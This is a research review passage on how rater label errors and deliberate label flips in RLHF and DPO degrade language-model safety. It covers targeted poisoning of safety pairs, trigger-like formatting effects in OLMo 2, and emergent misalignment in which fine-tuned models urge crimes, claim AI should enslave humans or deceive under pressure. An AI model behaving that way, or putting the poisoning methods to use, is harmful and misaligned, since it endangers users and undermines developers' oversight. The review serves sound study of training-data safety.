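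Suppose a chatbot refuses a certain request 99.9% of the time and complies in the remaining 0.1%. Label errors have led the reward model to score compliance one point above refusal. With a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.1, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of compliance by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the chatbot then complies 96% of the time. With β = 1, it would comply only 0.3% of the time. Real training normally stops well short of this optimum, but the example shows how label errors can turn a reply too rare to appear in ordinary testing into the usual one.

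The formula also makes the direction of the learned margin much more important than its size. If a safe reply and a harmful one are equally likely at first, then with β = 0.1 and the margins from the table above, the optimal chatbot gives the harmful reply about three times in 100,000 when 20% of the labels are flipped, and 99.9% of the time when 70% are. DPO has the same optimum, so in theory this applies to both methods.

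A reward model may also learn to reward the wrong feature of a mislabelled reply. If raters tend to approve dangerous instructions that appear in a story, "chosen" replies will contain more stories, and the reward model may learn to reward fiction. The chatbot can then raise its score by putting any harmful answer into a story, even on topics where the raters made no mistakes. This example is hypothetical, but reward models do rely too much on superficial features. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) measured the correlation between several such features and preferences. It averaged +0.36 for trained preference models and −0.12 for people, so the models favoured features that people, if anything, slightly disliked.

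*LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes an attack in which the attacker flips preference labels on one topic. The reward model learns the wrong preferences for that topic, and the normal reinforcement learning stage then trains the chatbot on the reward model's scores. Raters who consistently misjudge a topic could cause the same problem by accident.

The most extreme case on record came from a programming error. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler and colleagues (2019) were training a model to continue text in a positive tone. While reorganising their code, they accidentally flipped the sign of the reward, which has the same effect as reversing every label.

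A bug reversed the sign of the reward, which would usually produce gibberish, but it also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so training still kept the model close to natural language. The instructions told raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations. The model therefore learned to write only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only after the run had finished.

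This is the case e = 100% in the flip formula, where q = 1 − p. The more consistently the raters rejected explicit text, the more strongly the reversed reward favoured it, so careful rating does not protect against a reversal later in the pipeline. The incident also shows that a model trained on reversed preferences can remain fluent, so developers cannot rely on garbled output to reveal the error.

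### Safety results from deliberate flips

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025) directly compared random and concentrated label flips in safety data. They trained reward models with one and three billion weights on about 102,000 preference pairs from two safety datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and WildGuardMix. They then flipped between 0.5% and 5% of the labels, retrained the models from scratch and tested them on a standard benchmark that scores safety and ordinary chat separately.

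Some runs reversed the labels on randomly chosen pairs of replies. Others chose the pairs using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into thousands of simpler features. These runs reversed the labels on the pairs in which 32 safety-related features most clearly separated the chosen reply from the rejected one.

| Labels flipped | Safety, 1B model | Chat, 1B model | Safety, 3B model | Chat, 3B model |
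|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 89.4 | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| 5%, at random | 92.8 | 84.1 | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| 0.5%, clearest safety pairs | 83.1 | 89.1 | 86.9 | 90.8 |
| 5%, clearest safety pairs | 71.8 | 91.3 | 75.1 | 90.5 |

Reversing about 5,000 labels at random hardly changed the safety scores, although it lowered the chat scores by around five points. Reversing about 500 labels among the clearest safety pairs lowered the safety scores by eight or nine points. Reversing 5,000 of those lowered the safety scores by about 20 points but left the chat scores slightly higher than before, so a developer who only checked general quality would not have noticed the problem.

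Flipping the pairs with the largest gap in reward sharply lowered both safety and chat scores. This fits the prediction that the local flip rate matters more than the overall one, since the flip rate among these clearest pairs must have been far above the overall 5%. The kind of pair that is mislabelled seems to determine what the reward model gets wrong.

The 20 points are probably close to a worst case for that number of flips. The method selects the pairs with the starkest contrast between safe and unsafe, which raters are least likely to get wrong. Errors on borderline pairs would presumably do less damage. On the other hand, the study tests only the reward model. A chatbot trained with that model could learn to produce the replies it scores wrongly, and the benchmark cannot measure how harmful the chatbot would become.

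Researchers also introduce systematic label errors deliberately, flipping selected labels to give a model a chosen habit. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) flips labels in a real DPO dataset, one of four ways it alters the data to consistently favour the habit.

### Helpfulness results from deliberate flips

Most controlled label-flipping experiments measure the quality of a model's answers, so their results don't translate directly into harm rates. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion weights on 19,852 general-purpose comparisons, randomly flipping 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels. A separate reward model compared the fine-tuned model's answers to 2,000 prompts with those of a model trained by DPO on the unflipped labels. A win rate of 50% would mean the two models' answers were equally good.

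Plain DPO won 45.9% of comparisons with 10% of labels flipped, 41.7% with 20% and 34.5% with 30%. The optimum formula suggests that random flips at these rates should barely affect a fully trained model. They probably have a larger effect here because real training uses a limited number of pairs, each with one label, and stops after a couple of passes, so the wrong labels don't average out as fully as they do in the formula.

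Correcting DPO for the true flip rate helped only a little, and the corrected version still won only 40.0% of comparisons when 30% of labels were flipped. Newer losses designed to tolerate flips avoided the decline altogether. These results are for random flips. Luo and colleagues' theoretical guarantee for their own method requires the first round of DPO to point in roughly the right direction. They note that flipping even a minority of labels can prevent this if the flips depend on a feature of the data.

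*RLTHF* (2025) reversed labels that were probably already wrong. A model disagreed with 25% of the human labels in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, and with 20% of those in a dataset of summaries. The researchers reversed these labels and ran DPO on the original and altered versions of each dataset. The altered labels produced larger gains in win rate over the starting model, which suggests that the reversals fixed more errors than they introduced. Some of the reversals were presumably mistakes, so the 25% figure doesn't show that a quarter of the original labels were wrong. A higher win rate also doesn't show that the model became safer, because reversing a label in favour of a fuller and more obliging answer could raise the win rate while making the model less safe.

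### Reversed pairs in a released model's data

Reversed pairs also occur in the data behind publicly released models. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026), from the AI interpretability company Goodfire, found them in the preference data for OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute published the model from before and after DPO, along with the 378,000 preference pairs, so Xiao and Aranguri could look for behaviour that DPO had introduced and trace it to the data.

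They found that DPO made the model comply with some harmful requests if the user added an instruction about format. The model always refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, both before and after DPO. When the user added "no more than 50 words", it still always refused before DPO but complied in 95 of 100 attempts afterwards. The effect was stronger in the version with 32 billion weights.

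To find the pairs responsible, they collected 150 prompts on which the model complied only after DPO and only with a formatting instruction. For each prompt, they ran both the refusal and the harmful answer through the earlier model and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They subtracted the refusal's activations from the harmful answer's and averaged the differences across prompts to get a single direction, or probe, representing the change from refusing to complying. They then computed the difference in activations between the accepted and rejected replies in every training pair and ranked the pairs by how closely it matched the probe.

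In most of the top-ranked pairs, the request was harmful, the accepted reply complied and the rejected one refused. These requests often included detailed instructions on tone and format. To test whether such pairs caused the behaviour, Xiao and Aranguri edited the data, repeated DPO from the same starting point and measured the rate of harmful answers to 120 requests from real chatbot conversations. The reductions in the table are relative to the harm rate after DPO on the original data.

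| Change to the data | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the labels of those pairs | 78% |
| Remove all pairs with a reply from any of four source models | 84% |

The 30,000 pairs were about 8% of the dataset. Removing them didn't noticeably affect maths or instruction-following, while swapping their labels slightly lowered the maths score. Both changes made the model a little more likely to refuse harmless requests.

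Because the researchers retrained the model, the result is good evidence that the pairs contributed to the harmful behaviour, but it is weaker evidence that the labels were wrong. Xiao and Aranguri take the success of swapping as a sign that the data contain systematically mislabelled pairs. But swapping also adds as many as 30,000 examples that favour refusal, which would reduce compliance even if some of the original labels were defensible. For example, one of the five top-ranked pairs involves a request for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance, and reasonable raters could disagree about whether to refuse it.

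The lowest-ranked pairs suggest that the labels were at least inconsistent. In one of the bottom five, the accepted reply refuses to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television programme. When the researchers grouped similar pairs, they found one cluster of harmful requests in which the accepted replies complied and another in which they refused. After DPO, prompts resembling both clusters were more likely to get a harmful answer.

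These replies came from a pool of 20 models, several of which answered each prompt. GPT-4o, rather than a human rater, graded the answers. The highest-graded answer became the accepted reply, and the rejected one was drawn at random from the rest. A refusal cannot obey a word limit or adopt the requested tone, so a grader that rewards following instructions may well prefer a harmful answer that does both. That would explain why the model complied only when a formatting instruction was present, with the instruction acting like a planted trigger for bad behaviour.

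Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes the same pattern in a newer OLMo dataset of about 260,000 pairs and a related one called Tulu 3. DPO on these datasets improved general performance but made models more willing to answer certain harmful requests. Many of the responsible pairs set the request in a fictional world, and the accepted reply complied while the rejected one refused. After the team removed such pairs, the model refused again and kept most of the performance gains. The page also advertises the company's data-debugging product and gives no harm rates for this case, so the earlier study is stronger evidence.

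Tracing behaviour to individual pairs doesn't always work this well. The Alignment Forum post *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* tested several methods on supervised fine-tuning data, including variants of Goodfire's. For broad behaviours, removing the examples these methods flagged often worked no better than removing examples at random. The behaviour in OLMo 2 was unusually narrow, and the pairs behind it looked alike, which probably made them easier to find.

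## Harm that spreads beyond the mislabelled topic

In most of the experiments so far, the model stopped refusing harmful requests and began to answer them. In emergent misalignment, the model instead gives malicious answers to ordinary questions on subjects that the training data didn't cover. If rating errors can cause this, bad health answers that raters marked as safe could change the model's answers about money, politics or marriage.

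### The first report

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect by accident and published it in 2025. According to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, they fine-tuned GPT-4o and an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, on 6,000 examples of code with security holes that the user wasn't warned about. In conversations unrelated to programming, the models then recommended crimes and claimed that AI should enslave humans.

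*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two controls from the study. Models trained on secure code for the same prompts behaved normally, so coding data alone doesn't cause the effect. Models also behaved normally when trained on the same insecure code with only the requests changed to give a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Betley's team suggested that such a request explains the insecure code without any malice on the assistant's part.

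Safety labels depend on context in the same way. A rater can correctly approve insecure code requested for a security class, but approving the same code for a programmer who doesn't know it is insecure creates a false-safe label.

### Wrong advice in eight subjects

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) tested whether the effect was limited to code. The researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight subjects: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, maths and science. For each question, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. An obviously wrong answer might tell someone never to see a doctor. The subtly wrong answers had more technical detail and were harder to spot. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers.

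They tested every copy on 44 prompts, including "hey I feel bored", a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world, and messages from people in trouble. An answer counted as misaligned only if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Every set of wrong answers produced misalignment, and none of the sets of correct answers did. For example, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money.

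About 23% of the test prompts concern health and another 14% concern dangerous activities, so a model trained on bad health advice is tested partly on topics close to its training data. This overlap is less of a concern for the model trained on car advice.

Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. This may be partly because models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd answers, which the grader excluded. The result is still unwelcome, because raters are most likely to miss subtle errors.

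Lost refusals cannot explain these results. The team repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had no safety training and so had few refusals to lose. It became misaligned to a similar degree, although its misalignment score started at 7% instead of zero.

The effect also appeared in reinforcement learning, when the researchers rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for giving wrong answers. The model received only scores and had no bad replies to copy. A judge that consistently gave high marks to bad health advice might therefore have the same effect as a dataset containing such advice.

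### The "toxic persona" feature

To find out what had changed inside the models, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to split the activity in GPT-4o's middle layer into 2.1 million features. They ran the 44 prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning on wrong answers and ranked the features by how much their activity had risen. They then tested the top 1,000 by steering, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the model's activations while it generates text.

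The feature with the strongest effect ranked tenth. In ordinary text, it activates most on quotations from morally questionable characters, and in chat logs on prompts that tell the assistant to play a character without rules. The team named it the "toxic persona" feature. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and turning it down in the misaligned models led to fewer misaligned answers. The team limited the strength of both changes so that no more than 10% of the answers were incoherent.

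The proposed mechanism begins in the first stage of training, when the model learns to imitate many kinds of speaker, including unpleasant ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice makes the model more likely to give such advice, and one way it can do so is by strengthening the model's representation of a character who would give it. That character also has views on crime, power and other people, so the model's behaviour changes in those areas too.

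The team also checked whether the feature helps the model fit the training data, since steering alone would show only that the feature can produce malicious answers. They turned the feature up in the original GPT-4o, without changing any weights, and measured the loss on each dataset. The loss fell on all the datasets of wrong advice and rose on almost all the correct ones. Training that reduces the loss on wrong advice would therefore tend to strengthen the feature. After training on wrong answers, some of the reasoning models also referred to a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning.

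Choosing features for their effect on 44 prompts and then reporting that effect is somewhat circular. However, when the researchers ranked the features using only the training data, the toxic persona feature still came 58th out of 2.1 million.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that the model takes on a general evil persona. They collected 822 prompts from real chatbot conversations and used the model's activations before fine-tuning to measure each prompt's distance from the average training prompt. The fine-tuned model's answers tended to be more harmful on prompts closer to the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm across 12 combinations of model and dataset. When they instead instructed a model to be evil, the average correlation was close to zero.

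The correlation of −0.73 probably overstates how well distance predicts the answer to any single prompt, because the researchers averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the strongest correlation. Still, the pattern suggests that mislabelled health answers would do the most damage on questions similar to requests for health advice and less on dissimilar ones.

In another test, Li and colleagues changed the format of several datasets but kept the content. Bad medical advice, for example, became a Python function that returned the same wrong answer. The code versions produced 52.5% less misalignment on average. The team also extracted a "misalignment direction" from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice. The medical model's misaligned answers rose from 4.5% to 15.3%, but removing its own misalignment direction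 lowered them to 1.3%.

These results are evidence against a single cause that works the same way in every model, but they don't refute the OpenAI findings. Li and colleagues used open models and a different way of finding directions, so they did not test the toxic persona feature itself. Wang and colleagues had also noticed that the model trained on insecure code talked more about control and gave harmful advice less often than other misaligned models. A persona that fine-tuning strengthens mainly on inputs similar to the training data would fit both sets of results.

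### How much bad data it takes

In the main OpenAI experiments, every training answer was wrong. To see how much clean data would prevent the effect, Wang and colleagues kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. In health, broad misalignment appeared when 25% of the answers were subtly wrong. In code, it appeared only when 75% were insecure, and it was mild. At 5% bad answers, the toxic persona feature was already more active in both subjects, although the misalignment score on the 44 prompts was still zero. The researchers warn that 25% is not a lower bound, because deliberate poisoning can change a model's behaviour with much smaller shares of bad data.

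A toy calculation shows why such a threshold might exist and why it could vary. Treat the model as choosing between a helpful assistant and a malicious character, with every training reply as evidence for one or the other. Say a bad reply is *a* times as likely to come from the malicious character as from the assistant, and a good reply is *b* times as likely to come from the assistant. If a share *f* of *N* replies is bad, the data multiply the odds of the malicious character by

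a^(fN) / b^((1 − f)N)

The two kinds of reply balance when

f = log b / (log a + log b)

With *b* = 1.2, the balance point is 7% bad data when *a* = 10 and 21% when *a* = 2. If a bad reply looks like a mistake that any helpful assistant might make, *a* is close to 1 and the balance point is much higher.

The OpenAI team found that subtle errors did more harm than obvious ones, which is the opposite of what this reasoning predicts. An answer evidently doesn't seem more malicious just because it is more wrong. The obvious errors activated features for sarcasm and satire more strongly, so perhaps the model treated them partly as jokes.

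The calculation also assumes that the model has the same character in every conversation. Dubiński and colleagues showed that a model can behave like different characters in different contexts. They fine-tuned models on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful chat, then asked the usual test questions with and without an instruction to format the answer as a Python string. The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers.

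| Insecure code in the mix | GPT-4o, normal questions | GPT-4o, Python format | GPT-4.1, normal questions | GPT-4.1, Python format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

On the normal questions, GPT-4o seemed safe even when 90% of its training data was insecure code. With the Python instruction, it gave some misaligned answers even when only 5% of the data was insecure code, and not just about programming. In the first study, a code-like format had similarly raised GPT-4o's misalignment from 20% to 65%. The innocent requests for insecure code offered only partial protection. GPT-4.1 trained on that data behaved well on normal questions, but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the prompt mentioned preparing materials for a class.

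The chat data probably suppressed the effect so well because it looked nothing like the code. The model could use the format to tell the two kinds of example apart, as with the patched digits in the experiment by Clarke and colleagues. The OpenAI mixtures had no such cue because they combined good and bad answers to the same kinds of question.

Another experiment by Dubiński and colleagues is the closest of these to a systematic rating error. They trained models on recipes in which every fish dish was poisonous and every other dish was safe. When 20% of the recipes were for fish, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary test questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip rather than a road trip. With larger shares of poisonous recipes, the models also gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions, especially GPT-4.1.

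Other studies found different thresholds. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that adding unrelated chat data to bad financial, medical or sports advice reduced misalignment only slightly. The subject of the advice mattered far more, with financial advice causing the most misalignment and medical advice the least.

In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025), Hu, Wang and colleagues mixed bad medical answers into an ordinary instruction dataset and measured the models' honesty under pressure, for example when a salesperson's instructions encourage lying about a product. Adding bad data equal to 1% of the ordinary data lowered Qwen2.5-7B's honesty score by 25%, but Llama-3.1-8B's by only 8%.

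A second benchmark, which measures how often a model deceives, gave less consistent results. The Qwen model's deception rate rose from 18.9% with no bad data to 25.0% with 5%. The Llama model's rate fell from 25.7% to 21.1% over the same range, then rose to 30.6% with 30% bad data and fell to 26.7% with 50%. The same bad data can therefore seem harmful or harmless depending on the model and the test.

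*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* contradicts itself too much to provide a reliable threshold for how much incorrect data is harmful. The loss of accuracy and safety at 10% incorrect data, mentioned earlier, comes from its conclusion. The abstract says that 10–25% incorrect data badly damages accuracy "and not moral alignment", while the results section describes the effect on both as insignificant. A note on the graphs puts the first noticeable effect on moral alignment above 75%. Two of the three authors also work at Invisible Technologies, which sells training data and so stands to gain if readers believe clean data is essential.

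### Reversing the effect

A few mislabelled examples would be much less worrying if a small amount of good data could undo emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues tested this by further training a GPT-4o model, which they had previously trained on 6,000 insecure answers, on secure code. After 35 updates on four examples each, the misalignment score had fallen to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. They count this as 120 examples, though 35 times four is 140. The same number of updates on correct health advice lowered the score to 0.5%.

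The researchers say only that light fine-tuning can fix this kind of misaligned behaviour, not every kind. Even for this kind, some bad behaviours in a wider set of tests had not returned to normal after 180 updates. The model retrained on health advice also wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Good data from another subject seems mainly to stop the bad behaviour from spreading, while leaving more of the original habit in place.

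Dubiński and colleagues found traces of the effect after much longer retraining. After training GPT-4o on the insecure code, they trained it on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. It then gave almost no misaligned answers to the normal questions. With the Python instruction, it still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times as often as without it. That rate is low, but it shows that a clean result on standard questions doesn't prove the effect has gone.

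The order of the data may therefore matter as well as the amount. The same bad examples probably do less harm early in fine-tuning, when plenty of good data follows them, than at the end. For this reason, Wang and colleagues advise developers to prioritize checking the data used late in training.

### Some bad examples matter more than others

All these mixing experiments treat bad examples as interchangeable. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, a September 2026 study from the research group EleutherAI, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues tested this assumption on three of OpenAI's datasets, covering cars, careers and education. They trained OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 wrong answers from each dataset. They then ranked the answers by their influence on misalignment, using data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a behaviour. To check the ranking, they retrained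 the model on different selections of answers, 12 times for each selection.

The table gives the results for career advice, using OpenAI's 44 prompts. The figures are approximate.

| Training data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| All the wrong answers | 45% |
| A random fifth removed | 45% |
| The most influential fifth removed | 40% |
| The least influential fifth removed | almost 55% |
| The most influential 5% only | 60% |
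| The least influential 5% only | 20% |

Training on a random 5% of the data (295 answers) produced slightly more misalignment than training on the full set, so the other 95% added almost nothing to the harm. A random 1% was too little to cause substantial misalignment. But when the team repeated the most influential 1% (59 answers) so that training lasted as long as before, it produced most of the effect. Repeating the least influential 1% in the same way had barely any effect.

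One of the most influential answers advises a customer service worker to explain a career break as undercover work for an intelligence agency, while one of the least influential recommends a beginner's course to an engineer with 14 years' experience. But wrongness and overconfidence explained the ranking only moderately well, and removing the answers that a safety classifier rated most harmful made no significant difference. Paulo and colleagues say that they have no convincing account of what makes an answer influential. Part of the difference in influence may come from how well the model learns the task, since training on the least influential fifth also produced bad career advice less often.

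The ranking varies between models too. Two training runs of the same model gave rankings with a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice, and for careers and education it was sometimes negative.

This makes it hard to defend any single "safe" error rate, because an error rate counts every bad example equally. In a dataset of 6,000 answers, 5% is 300 errors. Training on about that many wrong answers alone produced 20% to 60% misalignment, depending on which ones they were. The OpenAI mixtures suggest that the same number mixed with 5,700 correct answers might leave the score on the 44 prompts at zero. A developer who measured the error rate perfectly would still not know which examples were wrong, how much they influenced the model, or what good data would counteract them. A rate that was safe for one model might not be safe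 for its successor, even with the same data.

### Errors by design and errors by accident

The main reason to doubt that this research applies to safety labels is that its training data differs from data with rater errors. The researchers produced the wrong answers in the OpenAI datasets by instructing one model to answer incorrectly. These answers are consistent in style, and the main experiments did not mix them with correct ones. Rater errors would usually be scattered among correct labels, and the bad replies would come from many sources.

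Wang and colleagues raise the possibility that the fine-tuned model absorbs something of the instruction to give bad answers from the text written under that instruction. Their reinforcement learning results suggest this isn't the whole explanation, because in those experiments the misalignment emerged from scores alone.

They also trained copies of GPT-4o on mistakes that people had made naturally. One dataset had 6,000 vulnerable functions from real software, another had 5,039 poor answers to maths questions, and a third had 1,876 flawed entries from a general question-and-answer collection. For comparison, they trained other copies on good human-written data of similar kinds.

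Some of these models gave misaligned answers, but the same models also wrote incoherently. Once the researchers excluded models above a set level of incoherence, misalignment was below 1% for every dataset. The bad datasets produced only slightly more misalignment than the good ones, and not consistently. The toxic persona feature was barely active. When GPT-4o lightly reworded the human answers, incoherence and misalignment both fell, which suggests that the unfamiliar human style caused much of both.

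This is the best evidence that ordinary human mistakes don't turn a model malicious, but it has gaps, because a wrong maths answer is not a harmful reply and code without its surroundings may not look dangerous. The team says its results don't rule out true emergent misalignment from human data, especially data with clearer malice. In the version of GPT-4o without safety training, even good human data made some existing harmful behaviours, including unprompted suggestions of suicide, up to three times as common.

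Harmless data can cause a little emergent misalignment. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for stronger evidence in misalignment research, describes fine-tuning models on odd but harmless preferences. After training on two such datasets, 5.88% and 4.52% of the models' coherent answers were misaligned. Another team had reported 4.01% after training on malicious code. A misalignment rate of a few per cent therefore doesn't show that mislabelled examples were responsible. The 45% in the EleutherAI study is much harder to dismiss on these grounds.

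Some rating errors would resemble the artificial datasets more closely. Raters often review replies from a single language model, so the replies they wrongly approve may share a style. If the raters know little about medicine, those replies may also share a subject and a type of error. They would then be much more like the subtly wrong health data than like 300 unrelated slips, although their errors would be unintentional.

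Hu and colleagues simulated a related problem, in which an assistant trained on its conversations with artificial users and on their feedback. When 10% of the users were biased, the assistant became significantly less honest. Because these users were consistently biased, the result applies more to raters who share a blind spot than to the occasional random mistakes of careful raters.

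## Errors made by human raters

Rating errors seem to do the most damage when they cluster, and whether they cluster depends on why raters make them.

### Where a false-safe label starts

Instructions to raters often don't define what counts as harmful, so a rater who sees nothing wrong with a cruel joke can label it harmless without breaking any rule. Bai and colleagues largely let their raters follow their own intuitions about harm, hoping that data from a diverse crowd would be worth as much as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. They chose raters by spot-checking their writing, not by measuring the quality of their labels. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) later audited the resulting dataset. Researchers who test models are often no more explicit about harm. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), a review of 76 papers on provoking models into bad behaviour, found that many borrow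 their criteria for harm from earlier datasets, classifiers or judge prompts without stating them.

A detailed definition of harm helps raters but also gives them more to check. In *BeaverTails*, raters compare each question and answer with 14 categories of harm, from privacy violations to animal abuse, and may mark it safe only if it poses no risk in any of them. If a reply is harmful in just one category, a rater who overlooks that category will wrongly label the reply safe. Raters then see the safety labels while ranking several replies to the same prompt by harmlessness, and they must rank every "safe" reply above every "unsafe" one. They will therefore also rank the mislabelled reply too high unless someone notices and flags the mistake.

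The rater also has to read closely enough to notice the harm. In *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), 123 people in the United States rated the same 350 conversations, in which other people had tried to provoke a chatbot. Each conversation came with 16 safety questions, and the median time to answer them was two minutes. That is seven or eight seconds per question, including the time to read up to five turns of conversation. The researchers discarded the work of 19 raters, some for working suspiciously fast and others for giving every conversation the same label. Haste probably leads to more false-safe than false-unsafe labels, since a rater who skims will usually notice fewer problems.

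At the median pace, rating all 350 conversations takes nearly 12 hours. Raters' attention presumably fades over that time, but it is hard to say how many errors fatigue adds. The DICES data include a timestamp for every response, so researchers could check whether raters miss more as they go on. Payment by the task also rewards speed. Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes workers who reused one template to produce many near-identical attacks on a chatbot. They were writing prompts rather than labelling replies, but raters paid by the task have the same incentive.

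Long conversations take more effort to read, and raters can miss a harmful passage among harmless ones. Bai and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on the effect of length. Their reward models predicted raters' choices somewhat better on the first exchange of a conversation than on later ones, where accuracy stayed nearly constant. If raters had chosen more and more at random as conversations grew, accuracy should have kept falling. This doesn't rule out systematic errors on long conversations, which a reward model can learn to predict well.

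Even a rater who reads carefully can miss a harm they lack the knowledge to recognise. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* gives the example of requests for bomb-making instructions or a recipe for methamphetamine. Without knowing about weapons or chemistry, a rater can't tell whether the answer would work, and the researchers were unsure whether their raters had that knowledge. Insecure code and the subtly wrong medical answers in OpenAI's experiments pose the same problem. Raters may not look up what they don't know. Bai and colleagues didn't expect their raters to do much fact-checking, and found that the raters often preferred replies with web links that didn't work.

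Unfamiliar language has a similar effect. Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) point out in *SalamahBench*, a safety benchmark for Arabic, that Arabic speakers may refer to mental health, religion or honour indirectly or through euphemisms. They are concerned with automatic filters, but a human rater from Cairo could also miss a veiled threat in Moroccan dialect.

DICES raters first say whether they understand the conversation and know its topic. A developer could use their answers to pass unfamiliar conversations to someone else. This only works when raters realise what they don't know. A rater who mistakes a slang term for an ordinary word won't report a problem.

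### Replies that look safe on their own

Even an expert can mislabel a reply if they can't see the message it answers. For example, a rater who sees only "Ask him how Dad's new family is doing" will probably mark it safe, even if it answers a user who wants to make their brother cry.

*On the Safety of Conversational Models* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduces DiaSafety, a dataset built around replies that seem safe alone but can be unsafe in context. The researchers collected replies from Reddit, existing datasets and chatbots. Raters first saw each reply alone, and the researchers kept it only if it seemed safe. The label then depended on both the reply and the message before it. In one example, a chatbot agrees with the user and says it would like to see "this" happen. The reply sounds friendly on its own, but the user had just praised a man for using violence.

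Of the 11,492 replies in the dataset, 5,181 (45%) are unsafe in context. All of them had been labelled safe when raters saw them without context. The researchers deliberately looked for replies of this kind, so the 45% does not estimate how often context changes a label in ordinary data. In two of the five categories, unqualified medical advice and agreement with toxic statements, classifiers supplied the in-context labels, which matched human labels in at least 92% of a sample.

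Some of the relevant context never appears in the conversation, such as what the user really wants. *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026) asked people to infer this from the prompt alone, then label the prompt as safe or harmful. The study used 1,275 prompts from the WildGuardMix safety dataset, chosen because a set of classifiers was unsure about them. The new labels matched the original ones on only 72% of the prompts, and where they differed, either label could be the wrong one. Most of the mismatches were on adversarial prompts, which often disguise a harmful request as fiction or education.

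### What agreement figures hide

Developers rarely know the true label, so they often measure inter-rater agreement instead. The simplest measure is the percentage of items on which two raters give the same label. Part of that agreement is luck, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the raters would agree if each kept their usual share of "safe" labels but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no higher than chance. Fleiss' kappa is a version for more than two raters.

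In *BeaverTails*, raters agreed on 81.68% of safety labels. About 45% of the labels are "safe", so chance agreement is roughly 0.45² + 0.55², or 0.505, and kappa is about 0.63. When raters compared two replies for harmlessness, they agreed only 60.91% of the time. Chance agreement for this task is 50%, so kappa is about 0.22. Both kappa values are rough estimates from the published percentages.

The table compares these figures with those for other safety data. One row comes from *CourtGuard* (2026), in which three raters applied a written safety policy from the industry group MLCommons.

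| Source | What raters judged | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BeaverTails* | Whether an exchange is safe | 81.7% | about 0.63 |
| *BeaverTails* | Which reply is less harmful | 60.9% | about 0.22 |
| *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* | Whether an attack succeeded | – | 0.49 |
| Sun and colleagues | Whether a reply is safe in context | – | 0.24 to 0.50 |
| Ferrao and colleagues | Whether a difficult prompt is harmful | – | 0.55 |
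| *CourtGuard* | Whether a reply is safe under a written policy | 87.7% (all raters) | 0.79 |

Some of the datasets are harder to label than others, so the rows can't be read as a ranking of the raters' skill. Agreement also depends on the form of the question. Anthropic's reviewers originally rated the success of each attack on a five-point scale, with a kappa of only 0.32. Reducing the scale to yes or no raised the kappa to 0.49.

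Low agreement doesn't necessarily mean the raters were careless. Sun and colleagues paid about $25 an hour, accepted only workers with good records and included test questions. Agreement (kappa) was still only 0.50 on whether a reply would offend the user and 0.24 on whether it ignored a risk to the user's health.

Bai and colleagues also compared their raters with Anthropic's researchers, and the two groups agreed on about 63% of roughly 320 comparisons. The sample mixed helpfulness with harmlessness, and the researchers suspected that it was unrepresentative, so the figure gives only a rough idea of how reliable the harmlessness labels are.

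Percentage agreement is most misleading when unsafe replies are rare. For example, two raters might read 1,000 replies, both flag the same 10, and each flag another 10 that the other passes. They would agree on 98% of the replies, yet disagree about half of the replies each one flagged. Kappa would be 0.49, which reflects that disagreement better.

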